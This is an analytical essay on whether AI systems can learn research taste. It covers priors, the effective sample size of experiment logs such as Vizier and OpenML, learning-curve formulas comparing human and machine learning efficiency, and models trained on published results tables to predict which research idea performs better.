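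Even so, in November 2026, Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* still named the rapid mastery of new video games as one of the main differences between people and current AIs. Both findings may be right, because ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based, with fixed rules and no element of chance, while commercial video games are often fast and visually complicated. The models that Ying and colleagues tested on commercial games are several generations older than Astra, so it isn't clear how large the gap is now. In small worlds with fixed rules, though, people no longer learn more from each observation than machines do.

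### The prior in a language model

The program that needed 4 million actions had no prior, but a language model gets one from pretraining, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, including text about keys, doors and ladders. This gives it something like the researcher's 50 past cases on a huge range of subjects. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes the effect in ARC-AGI-3, where models start with strong expectations from other video games. When these expectations fit, a model can become competent within a few hundred actions, but when they don't, each further action reinforces the mistake.

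ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by two models that both scored under 1%. It found cases where a model settled on a wrong idea and could not abandon it. Dubey's players also stuck to a wrong idea about the princess.

Developers can also improve a model's prior by training it on related tasks. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on 307 hours of play by AI players, then tested it on 50 games it had never seen. The model's average progress through the tasks in those games rose from 14.3% to 31.2%, which was still far from mastering a new game.

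For research, the obvious source of a prior is the scientific literature, which no person could read in full. But papers leave out most failures. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas, 20 work, and papers report all 20 successes but only 8 of the 80 failures. A reader who took the papers at face value would put the success rate at 20/28, or 71%, rather than the true 20%. A learner that started with a prior centered on 71% and worth 50 cases would need nearly 500 real outcomes to bring its typical error down to 5 percentage points. Reading more papers of the same kind would make this worse, because the learner would become more confident without becoming more accurate.

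Supervisors and colleagues correct some of the misleading impression that published results give human readers. Models can partly correct for it themselves, since a lot of the text they are trained on discusses the problem. Logs of real experiments would be a better correction because they include the failures, and this may be a stronger reason to train on them than their size.

Models can also learn from examples in their prompt, without any change to their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Large Language Models* (2026) describes early evidence from GPT-3, whose accuracy on a trivia test rose from 64.3% to 71.2% when the prompt included worked examples. The researchers who tested GPT-3 could not tell whether the examples taught the model something new or only helped it recognize a kind of task from its training. This matters for taste because a new research problem may resemble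 nothing in the training data.

Artificial languages are a cleaner test because a model has to learn their rules from examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models of every size learned to tell valid from invalid strings almost perfectly after training on a few hundred examples (512, for instance). When the models learned from at most 32 examples in a prompt, the results varied much more between models. Larger models do seem to learn better from a prompt. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that larger models' predictions improve more steeply over the course of a text.

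This reply is seriously limited because a model that works out a game from its prompt will have to work it out again next time, unless someone saves its notes or trains it on what happened. Astra learned individual games faster than people do, but to develop the taste a scientist builds up over a career, it would also have to keep what it learned and combine lessons from many unrelated experiments.

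### From games to research

People may also be much less efficient at learning to choose research than at learning games. Dubey and colleagues noted that the priors their players needed most are the ones children acquire first. Babies have a basic concept of objects by two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and quickly recognize particular objects at around 18 to 24 months. Lake's participants also had relevant experience, since they had been reading and writing for most of their lives. Childhood doesn't prepare people to guess whether a new schedule for training corrections will help a language model.

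A new field of research may be closer to the version of the game with every cue hidden, where people moved almost at random. Researchers are somewhat better off than those players because they bring useful general habits to a new problem, such as changing one thing at a time and distrusting results that look too good. But they learned these habits from teachers and books, and models have been trained on the same advice.

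Rich feedback applies to research better than childhood priors do, at least for single runs. Developers can give it to models too, because training software can save loss curves and error patterns along with the final score. The objection therefore applies to logs that record only final scores, but much less to logs that also keep what a researcher would have looked at.

Projects rarely give feedback as clear as runs do. A project may fail because the idea was bad, because the best student left, or because a rival group published first, and hardly anyone repeats a failed project to find out which. People therefore often can't tell what a project's outcome should teach them, and they learn the most per outcome from runs.

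## How many independent lessons experiment records contain

Computers also log runs in larger numbers than anything else. Google's records of its own experiments contain about 120 billion of them. Such logs are repetitive, so their raw size is a poor test of premise 2, that developers can give an AI system far more outcomes than a scientist sees. The useful number is the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the whole log.

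### The records that exist

Google's log comes from Vizier, an internal service that helps engineers choose hyperparameters, the settings someone fixes before training starts. An engineer lists the settings and their allowed ranges, Vizier proposes a combination, the engineer tests it and reports the score, and Vizier proposes another. Each test is called a trial, and the whole series is called a study. *OmniPred* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database holds roughly 70 million studies and 120 billion trials from about 14,000 users. Most of the paper's examples involve machine learning, but some concern online advertising or protein design.

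Chen, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers*, trained a model called OptFormer on about 750,000 Vizier studies, which averaged 300 trials each. An example study in the paper has a name ("convnet on cifar10", meaning an image-recognition network and a standard set of small pictures), a goal (maximize accuracy), the method that picked the settings, and two settings with their ranges. In its trials, one combination of settings gave 69.5% accuracy and another gave 71.6%.

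The main public counterpart is OpenML, a website where researchers share datasets and results. A run on OpenML includes the model's predictions and settings, with links to the dataset and algorithm, and the server calculates the scores. Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2025), in *OpenML*, describe one collection of more than 4 million evaluations of seven algorithms on up to 119 datasets.

Other collections are deliberately exhaustive. For *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained each of 423,000 designs for a small image-recognition network three times at each of four training lengths. This produced about 5 million trained models and used over 100 years of chip time. They stored five numbers for each model: three accuracies, the training time and the number of parameters.

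*An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues, 2026) presents BBO-Pile, the largest public set of tuning records. It contains 557,100 searches of 100 evaluations each, or almost 56 million evaluations, but hardly any of them involved training a new model. To keep the cost down, Klein and colleagues took nearly all the scores from older collections or estimated them from the most similar recorded runs.

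Published leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on one test, cover a wider range of ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* started from 1,918 leaderboards for language tasks, copied from Papers with Code shortly before the site shut down. The dataset has 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 of them. Each entry contains a research goal, descriptions of two ideas and a label showing which one scored higher.

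Logs of AI agents could be more informative than any of these, since an agent can save its code, data and written conclusions after every experiment. Few such logs are public, and those tend to be small, like the 2,653 records of Wang and colleagues. According to *AI needs science's search history*, an essay in the investment firm publication Air Street Press, Anthropic took 129 decision points from its researchers' sessions with a coding agent in early 2026 and asked models what should happen next. It could do this because the researchers' tool logs everything by default. The leading AI companies presumably have far larger logs of their own training runs, but they keep them private.

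Laboratories outside computing mostly lack such tools, but the essay describes two exceptions. A mobile robot in Liverpool ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, using the results so far to choose each batch. A genome-editing group in Cambridge has begun to log its discussions as a branching graph, in which an idea splits when a meeting produces two plausible experiments and becomes inactive when people stop working on it.

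### Missing reasons and failures

Few of these records include the reason for an experiment. Song and colleagues print four examples of the text attached to Vizier studies. Three have an empty description, and the protein-design study doesn't identify the quantity it was meant to improve. The leaderboard team searched for explanations in papers that had tested both ideas of a pair, and ended up with explanations for 170 of the 10,619 pairs in its training set. When the team checked its test set by hand, it also found that about 8% of the descriptions of ideas were incorrect and another 4% were incomplete.

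Abandoned attempts are also rare in public records. On OpenML, experiments run on the user's own computer, so nobody else learns of a result unless the user uploads it. Bischl and colleagues reviewed 1,528 papers that cite the platform and found uploaded experimental results for only 27. Members of OpenML's core team had co-written 20 of those. Bischl and colleagues also note that contestants in competitions may hide their intermediate and negative results. A biomedical journal for negative results opened in 2002, but it had published only around 200 papers when it closed 15 years later.

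People may remove failures from a log before training on it. Song and colleagues dropped trials that users never evaluated and trials that crashed, for example because the chip ran out of memory. Dropping them is reasonable for a model that predicts scores, but an experimenter also needs to know which experiments will crash.

The most damaging omission from experiment records is probably the cause of each failure. Suppose 20 of 100 ideas would work, but bugs spoil 30% of all runs, whether the idea is good or bad. The log will contain 14 successes and 86 failures, and six of those failures will be good ideas. A model trained on the log would learn a success rate of 14% instead of 20%, and logging 100,000 ideas wouldn't correct the error. Careful studies can have this problem too. Air Street Press cites a review of 234 negative medical studies in which only 30% discussed whether the study was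 large enough to find an effect.

The essay proposes that labs write down, before each result arrives, the evidence they had, every option they considered, the expected result and cost of each, and the reasons for their choice. Afterwards they would add the outcome and how it changed their minds. Such a record would separate good decisions from lucky ones much better than a score does. But no log has results for ideas nobody tried. If a lab never used an electron microscope because it didn't own one, its records will make microscopes look like a poor choice.

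### A million runs in 2,000 sweeps

Complete and accurate records could still be repetitive. A *sweep* is a set of runs that test one method with many different settings. Suppose a log contains 1,000,000 runs in 2,000 sweeps of 500, and each sweep tests a different method. A learner wants to know how much new methods improve on the standard one on average. If a method is bad, most of its 500 runs will turn out badly, so the runs after the first few add little.

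Statisticians have a formula for this. Let n be the total number of runs and m the number in each cluster, which here is a sweep. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between the results of two runs from the same cluster. It is 0 when runs from one sweep are no more alike than runs from different sweeps, and 1 when all runs in a sweep give the same result.

Each result then has two parts: one that the whole sweep shares and one that belongs to the single run. If results have a variance of σ² overall, the shared part has variance ρσ² and the run's own part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the m runs of a sweep divides the second variance by m but leaves the first unchanged. The variance of a sweep's average is therefore

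ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m = σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m.

There are n/m sweeps, and they are independent of one another, so averaging across them divides this variance by n/m. The variance of the average over the whole log is

σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n.

An average of n_eff independent runs would have variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The denominator is the *design effect*, a term the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. With sweeps of 500 runs and ρ = 0.9, it is 1 + 499 × 0.9, or about 450, so the million runs are equivalent to about 2,200 independent ones.

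| Intraclass correlation ρ | Effective size of 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 167,000 |
| 0.1 | 19,600 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 |
| 0.9 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 2,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between runs in the same sweep reduces the log's effective size to about a sixth of its run count. At higher correlations, the effective size depends far more on the number of sweeps than on the number of runs. If the lab doubled every sweep to 1,000 runs at ρ = 0.5, the second million runs would add only about four effective observations. If it used those runs to test 2,000 new methods instead, the effective size would double to about 8,000.

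A fair comparison should apply the same discount to people. The busiest scientist considered earlier had completed 27,000 runs and led 90 projects. If each project is a cluster of 300 runs and ρ = 0.5, those runs are equivalent to about 180 independent ones. The log then has the equivalent of about 22 times as many independent runs as the scientist. That is far below the earlier ratio of over 10,000, which compared the log's runs with the scientist's projects, but not so far below the ratio of about 40, which compared runs with runs.

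The ratio of 22 favors the machine because it counts each sweep as a whole project. If each project contained ten sweeps, the log would cover only 200 projects, a little over twice as many as the scientist led. A million runs would therefore give the machine a large advantage only if they covered many projects.

### Effective sizes of real collections

The table below applies the formula to the collections above. The correlation of 0.5 and the choice of clusters are assumptions in every row, and the formula treats all clusters as equally large.

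| Collection | Entries | Clusters | Entries per cluster | Effective size if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard pairs | 11,488 | 724 leaderboards | 16 | 1,400 |
| BBO-Pile searches | 557,100 | 3,095 tasks | 180 | 6,200 |
| OpenML collection | 4 million | 119 datasets | 34,000 | 240 |
| NAS-Bench-101 | 5 million | 1 dataset | 5 million | 2 |
| Vizier studies used for OptFormer | 225 million | 750,000 studies | 300 | 1.5 million |
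| All of Vizier | 120 billion | 70 million studies | 1,700 | 140 million |

Results for pairs from the same leaderboard could be correlated. Suppose a learner tests a rule of thumb, such as preferring the idea that uses more training data, by checking whether it picks the winner of each pair. The rule will be right almost every time on a leaderboard where data matters a great deal, but may be no better than a coin toss on another. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the rule's success depends on the leaderboard. Nobody has published its value. If it were 0.1, the 11,488 pairs would be equivalent to about 4,600 independent ones, and if it were 0.9, about 800.

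The true figure is probably lower than the formula gives. The team formed every possible pair within a leaderboard before selecting those with suitable gaps in score. Five ideas make 10 pairs and 40 ideas make 780, so a few long leaderboards can dominate the data. The pairs also share ideas. A leaderboard with 20 ideas has 190 pairs, but the 19 gaps between neighbors in the ranking determine all of them. At most 3,586 ideas make up the 11,488 pairs, so the average idea appears in at least six. Even so, a few thousand effective lessons were enough to train a useful outcome predictor.

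BBO-Pile is repetitive. Klein and colleagues ran six search methods 30 times each on every task, using different random numbers each time, which gives 180 searches per task. The tasks are also alike, since 91.4% of them come from two older collections. The tasks belong to 102 search spaces (sets of settings with their allowed ranges), and 46 of these are copies of two others with one or two settings held fixed. The half million searches therefore provide perhaps 56 observations of how search spaces differ.

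Some entries in a log are duplicates. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), a later collection of image-recognition networks, covers every way of choosing one of five operations for each of six connections, which gives 15,625 combinations. Some of the operations do nothing, so many combinations describe the same network, and only 6,466 are structurally different. The collection includes training results for all 15,625. Ying and colleagues removed duplicates from NAS-Bench-101 before training, but near-duplicates remain. The accuracies of two networks were correlated unless about six or more changes separated them.

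Vizier is the best case for premise 2, but its trials are repetitive. Song and colleagues note that the later trials of a study may converge on a single solution, and that some of the heaviest users are automatic software tests, whose studies they left out. Studies by one user may also be alike, because a team often tunes similar models repeatedly. There are about 5,000 studies per user. If we again assume a correlation, this time of only 0.1 between any two studies by the same user, the 70 million studies would be worth about 140,000 independent ones.

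That is still over 500 times the number of projects a scientist leads and closely watches in a career. Premise 2 therefore holds for lessons about tuning, even after a harsh discount. But a Vizier study starts after someone has decided what to build and which settings to vary, so it contains little information about those decisions.

### One log, several counts

A log's effective size depends on the question. Suppose the 500 runs of a sweep differ in their learning rate, which sets the size of the corrections the model makes during training. They provide hundreds of observations about how this model's error depends on its learning rate, but roughly one observation about which learning rate suits a new method, and one about whether the method was worth trying. If a project consists of ten sweeps, each sweep provides a tenth of an observation about whether the project was a good choice.

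A high correlation between runs in the same sweep helps when comparing settings within that sweep. Subtracting one run's result from another's cancels the part they share, so the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ)σ², compared with 2σ² for two runs from different sweeps. At ρ = 0.9, the variance is one tenth as large for a comparison within a sweep.

NAS-Bench-101 is an extreme example. All its models use the same set of images and the same training recipe, so it provides almost no evidence about which designs work for language or for larger images. But it's excellent for measuring the effects of small design changes. Ying and colleagues found that replacing an operation that covers a three-by-three patch of the image with one that covers a single point lowers accuracy by 1.16 percentage points on average, a difference no scientist could learn from a few dozen trained networks.

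Logs of runs are therefore most useful for the parts of research taste that people already learn fairly well, such as choosing the next run within a fixed setup. For choosing projects, each project provides only one independent lesson, however many runs it contains, so large logs lose most of their advantage.

Random variation further reduces the value of single runs. Training starts from random numbers determined by a seed, so two runs with the same settings but different seeds give slightly different results. Suppose a new method lowers the error by 0.01 on average, and the standard deviation between seeds is also 0.01. If a researcher runs the old and new methods once each, the new one will look worse about 24% of the time. Averaging three runs of each reduces this to 11%, and averaging ten reduces it to about 1%. Repeated runs are therefore useful, but those 20 runs together produce only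 one reliable lesson.

Luck can affect rankings even in the largest collections. Ying and colleagues trained each of their networks three times, but 11 others still scored so close to the best one that its lead could be luck. A model trained to prefer the top network over those 11 would partly be learning noise.

Seed noise also makes ρ easy to misread. Adding noise to every run lowers the correlation within a sweep, which raises n_eff even though the log has become less informative. n_eff is the equivalent number of independent runs of the same quality, and each of those runs is now noisier too.

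### Variety on purpose

People run sweeps to get one method to work, but an AI system that gathers outcomes in order to learn could spread its runs across many ideas. If a lab spent the same million runs on 500,000 ideas, testing each one twice, then at ρ = 0.5 the log would be worth about 667,000 independent runs instead of 4,000. New runs are expensive, but this plan would use no more computing than the sweeps did.

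The ideas would have to differ substantially, though, and one AI system may keep proposing versions of the same few. If the 500,000 ideas were variations on 1,000 themes, and runs within a theme had a correlation of only 0.1, the log would be worth just under 10,000 independent lessons, which is still more than the sweeps provide but far fewer than 667,000. People also limit what such a system explores. The robot in Liverpool found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with, but its operators had chosen the goal and the ten variables it explored.

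Air Street Press suggests a cheaper way to add variety. When a lab has two plausible next experiments, it would sometimes run both, so the record includes the one it would normally have dropped. A small share of such cases would help a model learn whether the lab's choices were good, not only how to imitate them.

A learner that covers many fields might also use patterns too weak to notice in any one field. Telling a 30% success rate from a 20% one takes about 290 methods of each kind, and a log of 2,000 independent methods could easily contain that many. Clustering reduces how much each project contributes, but a machine can still collect far more clusters than a person can.

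Song and colleagues tested whether this works on Vizier data. They trained a small language model to predict a trial's score from its settings and the text attached to the study, and measured the average error as a share of the gap between the study's best and worst scores. The error was 0.19 with 26,300 studies of automated model-building and 0.15 with 540,000, so it took about 20 times as many studies to cut the error by a fifth.

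The improvement depended on the text. When Song and colleagues replaced the names of settings and options with meaningless codes, the error was 0.44 with the smaller set and 0.43 with the larger one. The codes still identified which trials belonged together, but not when two studies were tuning the same kind of thing. Without some description of each experiment, a learner may gain almost nothing from more clusters.

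They also tested 1,000 studies that engineers had created after the training data ended. A model trained on the older data had an error of 0.68 on these, which is very poor. After some further training on trials from each new study, its error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.28 for the same kind of model without the older data and 0.25 for the best conventional method. The older data helped only when combined with some results from the new study.

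That is a problem for judging ideas that have no results yet. But the test may be too harsh, because it required the model to predict the actual score. A model can be wrong about the general level of scores in a new study and still rank two options correctly, which is usually all a researcher needs.

The wrong kind of variety can also make a model worse. Song and colleagues trained a model on artificial mathematical functions and then adapted it to the studies of automated model-building. Its error was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for a model that started with no training. Artificial experiments are easy to produce in huge numbers, but this result is a reason not to choose training data only for its size.

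### Measuring ρ for research decisions

None of these collections comes with a measured ρ for research decisions, so every effective size above depends on an assumed value. To measure ρ, someone would need a log of decisions and their outcomes, labeled by project, with at least two decisions from each of many projects. They could then estimate it by comparing how much outcomes vary between projects with how much outcomes vary overall.

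Suppose 20% of logged decisions turn out well. The variance of this yes-or-no outcome is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If projects' underlying success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the variance between projects is 0.04, and ρ is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25. A log of 1,000 decisions from 100 projects would then carry about as much information as 308 independent ones.

The measurement would need to cover teams and fields as well as projects, because projects by the same team are alike too. It would also need some repeated runs to separate the effect of the random seed from real differences. The hardest part is deciding what counts as a good outcome, because a decision to drop an idea may look wasteful for a year and then prove right.

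A more direct method would not use ρ. Developers could train one model on 10,000 records from 20 projects and another on 10,000 records from 2,000 projects, then test both on projects that neither has seen. If the second model did much better, they could retrain it on fewer records until the two performed equally well. If they matched at 500 records, the 10,000 records from 20 projects would be about as useful as 500 varied ones for that decision.

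A test of whether learned research taste carries over to new settings would need to hold back whole laboratories or fields from training. Klein and colleagues took a similar approach when they tested their models. They kept all the searches from one task together, so that no model was trained and tested on searches from the same task. They also held back seven entire search spaces, because success on a new task in a familiar space doesn't guarantee success in an unfamiliar one. Air Street Press proposes a test of this kind for research taste, in which one model learns from papers alone and another from papers plus decision histories, and both rank the next experiments on unfamiliar projects. If the histories helped only in the lab that produced them, more records from that lab would do little to help other labs.

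## How much extra experience makes up for slower learning

A log of a million runs can hold about 22 times as many independent lessons as a busy scientist's own runs. If an AI system learns as much from each lesson as a person does, the extra lessons should make it the better judge. But it may need far more than 22 times the experience to match the scientist if it learns less from each one. A learning curve lets us compare the effect of more outcomes with the effect of faster learning.

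### The break-even formula

A learning curve gives a learner's error after n outcomes. A common form is

E = E∞ + k·n^(−β).

E is the error, such as how often the learner backs the worse of two ideas. E∞ is the floor, the error that would remain after unlimited experience, for instance because luck decides some results. Experience can remove the rest. k sets the size of this removable error, so a learner with a larger k makes more mistakes after the same number of outcomes. The exponent β sets how fast the removable error shrinks. With a hundred times as many outcomes, it falls to a tenth if β is 0.5, but only to 63% if β is 0.1.

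Take a person and an AI system with the same floor and the same β, where the system's k is r times as large. If the person has seen n_p outcomes and the system n_s, their errors are equal when

r·k·n_s^(−β) = k·n_p^(−β).

Cancelling k and rearranging gives

n_s / n_p = r^(1/β).

For r = 3, the system needs about 23 times as many outcomes as the person if β = 0.35 (3^(1/0.35)), and about 59,000 times as many if β = 0.1 (3^10).

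For example, suppose luck keeps both error rates from falling below 20%. After each has seen 100 outcomes, the person picks the worse idea 30% of the time and the system 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The system's removable error is 30 points and the person's is 10, so r is 3. The table shows the system's error as it sees more outcomes, while the person stays at 100 outcomes.

| Outcomes the system has seen | Its error if β = 0.35 | Its error if β = 0.1 |
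|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 2,300 | 30% | 42% |
| 1 million | 21% | 32% |
| 5.9 million | 21% | 30% |

After a million outcomes, the system is far ahead of the person and almost at the floor if β = 0.35, but slightly behind the person if β = 0.1.

By the same formula, a system with R times as many outcomes can make up for a k up to R^β times as large. With 22 times as many, it can make up for a k about 3 times as large if β is 0.35, but only about 1.4 times as large if β is 0.1.

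### How steep learning curves are

These values of β are close to the ends of a range measured in machine learning. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. They started with small slices of large datasets, roughly doubled the slice each time, and recorded how the error fell. The measured β was usually between 0.07 and 0.35, lower than the 0.5 or 1 that most earlier theory had predicted. At a β of 0.07, a learner with three times the k needs about 6.5 million times as many outcomes to reach the same error.

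Better model designs lowered k but left β unchanged within each of the four areas. This supports assuming that two machines share the same β, but a person's may be different. If a person learned with a β of 0.35 and a machine had the same k but a β of 0.1, the machine would need 10 million outcomes to match the person's 100. The ratio of machine outcomes to human outcomes would grow as the person saw more.

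The exponent can depend on the setup even for one task. In translation, Hestness and colleagues got 0.36 and 0.30 from two models of fixed size, but 0.128 when they let the model grow with the data. For r = 3, an exponent of 0.36 requires 21 times as many outcomes, while 0.128 requires about 5,300 times as many.

*Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives similar curves from a very simple model, in which β depends on how common each case is. Error falls slowly when rare cases make up much of what the learner has to judge. That may well be true of research ideas, since a new idea is usually unlike most earlier ones. According to the paper, many but not all distributions of data lead to a curve of this shape.

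Nobody knows β for research taste. The closest thing to a measured learning curve is in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, which trained models to pick the more cited of two papers from the same field and period. Over 720,341 training pairs, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 77.3% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 69.7% to 82.7% for one with 30 billion. Each tenfold increase in the number of pairs added roughly the same number of percentage points. That is good evidence that this kind of judgment doesn't level off early. But the trend can't continue past 100%, and the paper estimates neither β nor the floor.

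It also tested whether outcomes from other fields help. A version of the larger model trained only on the 75,530 computer science pairs got 82.7% of the computer science questions right, and the version trained on all the pairs, most of them from physics, got 83.5%. The full set was nearly ten times as large but added less than one point, though the smaller model gained about three. In physics, the full training set made a difference of ten points. So the n in the formula should mainly count outcomes from the field in question.

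The value of r for taste is also unknown. Estimates of the gap between people and machines usually compare amounts of data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of language by adulthood, while the strongest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. This ratio corresponds to r^(1/β), not r, so on a shallow curve a modest difference in k could produce it. At β = 0.1, r would be about 3.

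Larger models learn more from the same data, but Patel calculates that even one with unlimited parameters would need about a tenth as much data as current models. This is partly because, in a model that makes the best use of its computing, roughly half of the removable error comes from limited size and half from limited data. If unlimited size removes the first half, the error from limited data can double without raising the total. With a learning-curve exponent of about 0.3, that cuts the data needed by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about 10.

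*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that such comparisons ignore most of what people bring to a task. A child learning words also sees, hears and touches the things they describe, and a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has had almost two decades of other experience. A model with a better prior also learns more about research from the same data. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the same 6,000 pairs of ideas raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 25 points but the older GPT-3.5-turbo's by only 9. Since GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people, r may already be below 1 for lessons that fit in a prompt.

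### When no number of outcomes is enough

The break-even formula assumes that both learners have the same floor. If the system's floor is higher than the expert's current error, the system can never catch up, whatever its k and β. In the example above, a system with a floor of 31% would stay behind an expert who errs 30% of the time, even after a trillion outcomes.

The system also needs far more outcomes if its floor is only slightly below the expert's error. If the floor were 28%, the system would have to reduce its removable error to 2 points instead of 10. With the same k and β = 0.35, this would take about 230,000 outcomes instead of 2,300.

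A model can have a high floor because it is too small. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, while a server for a leading language model has over 1,100. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with the company's self-driving software, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the onboard computer limits how reliable the car can become, however many miles customers drive.

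Research models run in data centers, so size is less likely to limit them. Missing information probably limits them more, because more records of the same kind can't supply what a log leaves out, such as why a run failed.

### Taste as a stock that wears out

Oliver Sourbut's essay *You can't skip exploration* treats taste as a feel for which experiments will be informative, learned from experience in a particular field. On this account, an AI system could choose better experiments by observing more of them, by learning more from each one, or by thinking longer about what to try next. The learning curve describes how many more observations make up for learning less from each.

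The returns to thinking longer fall quickly, at least in the simplest case. If a system generates proposals whose quality follows a bell curve, and can always identify the best one, the best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Identifying the best one takes taste, so deliberation can't fully replace experience. The system can do better by refining its proposals instead of just generating more. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the returns to longer deliberation in *TasteVal*.

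Sourbut also treats taste as a stock that loses value over time, and points out that this can happen very fast in AI. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If lessons lose 30% of their value each year, a 30-year career leaves a scientist with

1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7²⁹ ≈ 3.3

years' worth of fresh lessons. If they lose 5% a year, the total is about 16 years' worth.

If experience loses 30% of its value each year, an archive of old experiments keeps less than 3% of its value after ten years. But a scientist's old experience loses value too, so depreciation alone doesn't favor either the AI or the scientist. If both keep observing experiments, the ratio of the AI's accumulated experience to the scientist's eventually matches the ratio of new experiments they see each year.

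Commenters on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, another online essay, disagreed about the size of that ratio. One expected AI systems to gather more data in under a year than a human expert sees in a lifetime. Another replied that only experience relevant to the frontier counts, and that getting it requires contact with frontier experiments. The response was that people face the same restriction. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, an expert might see 10 of them, while an AI system could learn from all 1,000.

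Depreciation could still be worse for AI if it needs more examples of each new method. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this a paradigm tax. An AI system might match people at today's methods because it has read millions of documents about them, then invent a better method that nobody has written about. It could fall behind people again until it had produced enough examples to learn from. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it.

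There is a little evidence that one kind of taste lasts for at least a year. The larger model in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* learned from papers published through 2024 and then judged pairs of papers from 2025 with 83.1% accuracy, about the same as on older papers. But the pairs in the two tests were selected differently, and what scientists cite may change more slowly than which training methods work.

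### One career or a whole laboratory

An expert who runs 10 of a field's 1,000 experiments also learns from colleagues, through conversations, papers and new hires. Much of what the colleagues learned doesn't reach the expert, and Sourbut suggests this is because a description carries less information than the experience. But one participant in the exchange about frontier experiments thought that people within a company probably pass on quite a lot of what they learn.

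The machine's advantage depends on how much is lost when researchers pass lessons to each other. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who each see n outcomes of their own, and a system learns from all 100n. If the researchers learned nothing from each other's outcomes, the system would have 100 times as much experience as any one of them. If each picked up a tenth of the lessons from every colleague's outcomes, each would have the equivalent of n + 99 × 0.1n, or 10.9n, outcomes, and the system would have about 9 times as much experience. If each picked up half, it would have about twice as much. At β = 0.35, a 100-fold advantage makes up for a k five times as large, while a 9-fold advantage makes up for one 2.2 times as large.

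Copies of a model share what training teaches them more completely than people share experience, because every copy has the same weights. But what one copy learns during its work reaches the others only through its notes or further training. The notes can include the full log of its work, which another copy can read much faster than a person can.

Training also loses much of the information in a finding. Forethought points out that current models learned about the transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, not from the original paper. Adding one report of a new finding to the next model's training data would teach it little. A model that learns slowly from experiments will therefore also be slow to absorb what its copies have found, unless developers turn each finding into many varied examples.

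The larger advantage of copying may be that developers have to train the model only once. A scientist who experiments for ten years completes 900 runs. If a system needed 23 times as many, at 65 hours per run, it would use about 150 years of chip time. That would be far too much to spend on educating one scientist, but it is affordable for a model that could advise every researcher in a company. *The data black hole at the center of AI* makes the same point about office work, where developers can spread the cost of inefficient training over billions of sessions. But if the system needed 59,000 times as many runs as the scientist, they would take almost four years on 100,000 chips, and many of the early lessons would be out of date by the end.

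Pooling the experience of many people is cheaper. Forethought calculates that 1,000 workers in one job who recorded their screens and surroundings for four months would provide about 300 years of experience. This is only ten careers' worth, which at β = 0.35 makes up for a k 2.2 times as large. The plan depends on AI systems learning about as efficiently as people by the time it is carried out, which Forethought expects.

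The system should be compared with whoever makes the decision now. That may be a single researcher choosing the next run, who draws on their own outcomes and whatever they have absorbed from others, or a whole laboratory deciding which method goes into its next large model, which draws on everything its members know together. The laboratory's members have already seen every outcome in its log, so a system trained only on that log has no more outcomes to learn from than they had. It could still decide better by combining the lessons more completely than the members do in a meeting. To learn from more outcomes than the laboratory has, it would need records from other laboratories, which the leading companies keep private, or extra runs made for its training.

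## Models trained on published results to predict which idea works

Published papers are the largest collection of other laboratories' results available for training. They leave out most failures, but nearly every machine-learning paper has a table comparing a new method with older ones. Wen and colleagues turned these tables into thousands of questions about which idea worked better, to test whether a model can learn to predict results better than experts.

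### Making questions out of results tables

Wen and colleagues collected papers from leading conferences on machine learning, language, computer vision and robotics. A language model extracted each paper's research goal, the ideas it compared and their scores, then summarized each idea without the results. Authors often describe rival methods only briefly, so the model summarized those methods from the papers that first proposed them.

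Each question pairs two ideas from the same paper, since scores from different papers may reflect different settings. One pair might be two ways of getting a language model to answer harmful requests, and the question would be which succeeds more often. The winner is the idea that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests). Wen and colleagues dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks.

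The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and tested it on another 1,585. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's original training data ended, so the model could not have read the result. Students also checked the test pairs against the papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

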